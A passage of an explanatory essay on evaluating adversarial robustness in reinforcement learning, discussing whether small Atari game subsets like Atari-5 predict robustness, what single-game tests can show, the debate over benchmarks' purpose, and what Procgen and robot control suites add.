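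| Games of the 2013 DQN paper | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders | 0.756 | 39% |

Ms. Pac-Man is not in Atari-5 but is in the validation set, which Aitchison and colleagues recommend for tuning an algorithm before the final test. Breakout and Space Invaders are in neither set. They are among the seven games of the 2013 DQN paper, which together predict the median less well than Name This Game does alone, probably in part because several of them have become too easy. Aitchison and colleagues attribute Pong's poor predictions to its low maximum score, which most algorithms reach.

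A small set of games can work because scores on many games are correlated. The most closely correlated pair is Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, another maze game with similar rules, so adding Alien to a test that already includes Ms. Pac-Man provides less new information than adding a very different game. Atari-5 poorly predicts scores on games with rare rewards, and Aitchison and colleagues advise testing those separately.

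A subset of games that accurately predicts clean scores may not predict robustness. The 62 algorithms differ in how well they learn to play, and the weights in Atari-5 reflect how those differences carry over from game to game. A defence can greatly improve the score under attack without changing the clean score, or it can lower the clean score and still help under attack. Atari-5 could represent the first effect badly because it was fitted without scores under attack.

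Even on Q*bert, one of the Atari-5 games, PPO beats A2C without an attack but did much worse than A2C under the strongest attacks that Fujimoto and colleagues tried. The best game for ranking algorithms by skill may therefore give the opposite ranking for robustness.

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that scores under attack also depend strongly on how well the experimenter tunes the attack's settings. If a learned attacker is well tuned for Breakout but not for Phoenix, the defence will look better on Phoenix because the attack is weaker, not because of the game.

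*ARLBench* (2024) shows how much the choice of subset depends on its purpose. It selects environments for comparing methods that tune hyperparameters automatically, with a different subset for each of three learning algorithms. The subsets correlate with their full sets at 0.92 to 0.95. Choosing a subset for robustness would take similar work, starting by measuring what share of learned performance many different defences retain across the whole suite under equally well-tuned attacks. Published tests on three or four games cannot supply those measurements.

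### What a single game can establish

A small test can be enough to refute a universal claim, such as "agents trained this way resist every attack within the budget", because the claim must hold in every game and a single failure disproves it. Sun and colleagues needed only Road Runner to show that an agent trained with RADIAL was far less robust than its original test had suggested.

One game can also show where a defence stops working. In the 2024 study of Q-learning mentioned above, one version of SA-DQN kept a perfect score of 21 on Pong under PGD with a budget of one grey level. With a budget of three grey levels, it averaged −19.4, close to the lowest possible score. This result is enough to establish that the defence can collapse when the budget triples, but more games are needed to find out how often that happens. Similarly, Blüml and colleagues could have shown with Pong alone that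 an agent can fail on an easier game, but they needed the 17 games they tested to claim that agents consistently fail this way.

A single game is also suitable for a controlled study of a mechanism. When Beylier and colleagues changed only the size of the replay buffer, DQN's attention to the bricks in Breakout also changed. Repeating the experiment on ten more games would show how widely the effect applies, but the evidence that buffer size matters in Breakout does not depend on them.

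Even these narrower claims require enough training runs. Showing that a training method usually fails on Breakout requires training several agents with it, because one failed agent proves only that failure is possible. Similarly, a success on one game proves only that success is possible on that game against the attacks tested.

A researcher with an explanation of how a defence works can choose games to test it. If the defence is supposed to work by protecting small moving objects, the test should include games where the decisive object is small and others where it is large. A larger benefit in the first group would support the explanation and help predict results on new games. An unexplained benefit on three familiar games does not provide a basis for such predictions.

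### The debate over what Atari benchmarks are for

Jordan and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on benchmarks to prove that an algorithm is better than others. In their survey of 144 experimental reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks. Only 35% included what Jordan and colleagues call scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works.

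Their main objection is that reliable rankings require so much computation. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples to see how often the usual confidence intervals would be misleading. When each environment had equal weight, the intervals became reliable only at about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, unless one algorithm was better in almost every environment.

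This result is much more pessimistic than Agarwal and colleagues' finding that intervals work well with about ten or more runs. The two studies used different environments and summaries, and Jordan and colleagues also adjusted their intervals for many simultaneous comparisons. Ten runs may therefore be enough to estimate one algorithm's IQM over 26 games but far too few to rank eight algorithms. Neither study supports ranking algorithms from three games with one run each.

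Jordan and colleagues suggest using controlled experiments as the main evidence, then benchmarks to check that an idea still works in more complicated settings. For example, they studied exploration in a small four-room maze. Restarting the agent in rarely visited places improved its decisions across more of the maze, an improvement that would not have shown up in a score from the usual starting point. However, a mechanism found in a small maze may not matter when a neural network learns a game from pixels.

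Castro agrees that understanding should come before rankings, but he defends the Atari games as a way to gain that understanding. He concedes that scores have become hard to improve and that many researchers consider the benchmark exhausted. In his view, this matters only if the goal is to play Atari well. The games remain useful because researchers know them well and professional designers made them for people, not to suit a particular learning algorithm. Researchers can also extend them, as the OCAtari project did by adding lists of objects.

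Castro recommends tuning on one set of games and testing on another, and paying more attention to individual games than to aggregate scores. He also co-wrote the 2021 study that promoted the IQM. His advice is compatible with using the IQM, because we can use an aggregate score to check whether a method helps overall and the per-game results to see which games it helps on. Testing each game separately requires a correction for the number of tests.

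Castro's approach makes a three-game robustness test easier to defend if the paper limits its conclusion to those games and investigates why the results differ. It does not make the games representative. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) raises the same issue for a simulated hopping robot and concludes that researchers still need to work out what their benchmarks represent.

### What Procgen and other suites add

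An Atari game usually starts the same way and has a fixed design, so an agent is trained and tested on nearly the same situations. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, which generates levels by program so that agents can be trained and tested on different levels.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on Procgen levels that always came in the same order, as they do in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. In a second experiment, with separate training and test levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about equally well on both.

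An agent could appear robust on Atari because it has learned how to respond in a small number of familiar positions. Procgen can test whether a defence still works in unfamiliar situations, because researchers can attack an agent on levels it has not seen before.

However, Cobbe and colleagues found that the Nature-CNN, the usual baseline, almost completely failed to train on Procgen, so they used the IMPALA-CNN instead. Researchers who tested a defence only on the Nature-CNN would have to show that it also works with another network before they could learn much about it from Procgen.

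Procgen also has limits as a sample of tasks. All 16 games use colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and the same 15 actions, and reinforcement learning researchers designed them as benchmarks. Castro regards such purpose-built suites as more open to bias than games made for people. Using more games also does not guarantee reliable comparisons. When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined claimed improvements on Procgen, they found that many of the newer methods had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

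Control tasks differ more from Atari, because the agent typically receives measurements of a simulated robot's body instead of an image and chooses forces instead of joystick positions. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) tests its defence on four Atari games and four simulated robots. The version for robots had the best worst-case reward on all four robots, but the improvement ranged from 31% on a four-legged robot to 304% on a two-legged walker. A defence can therefore perform best on every task in a test and still help about ten times as much on one task as on another.
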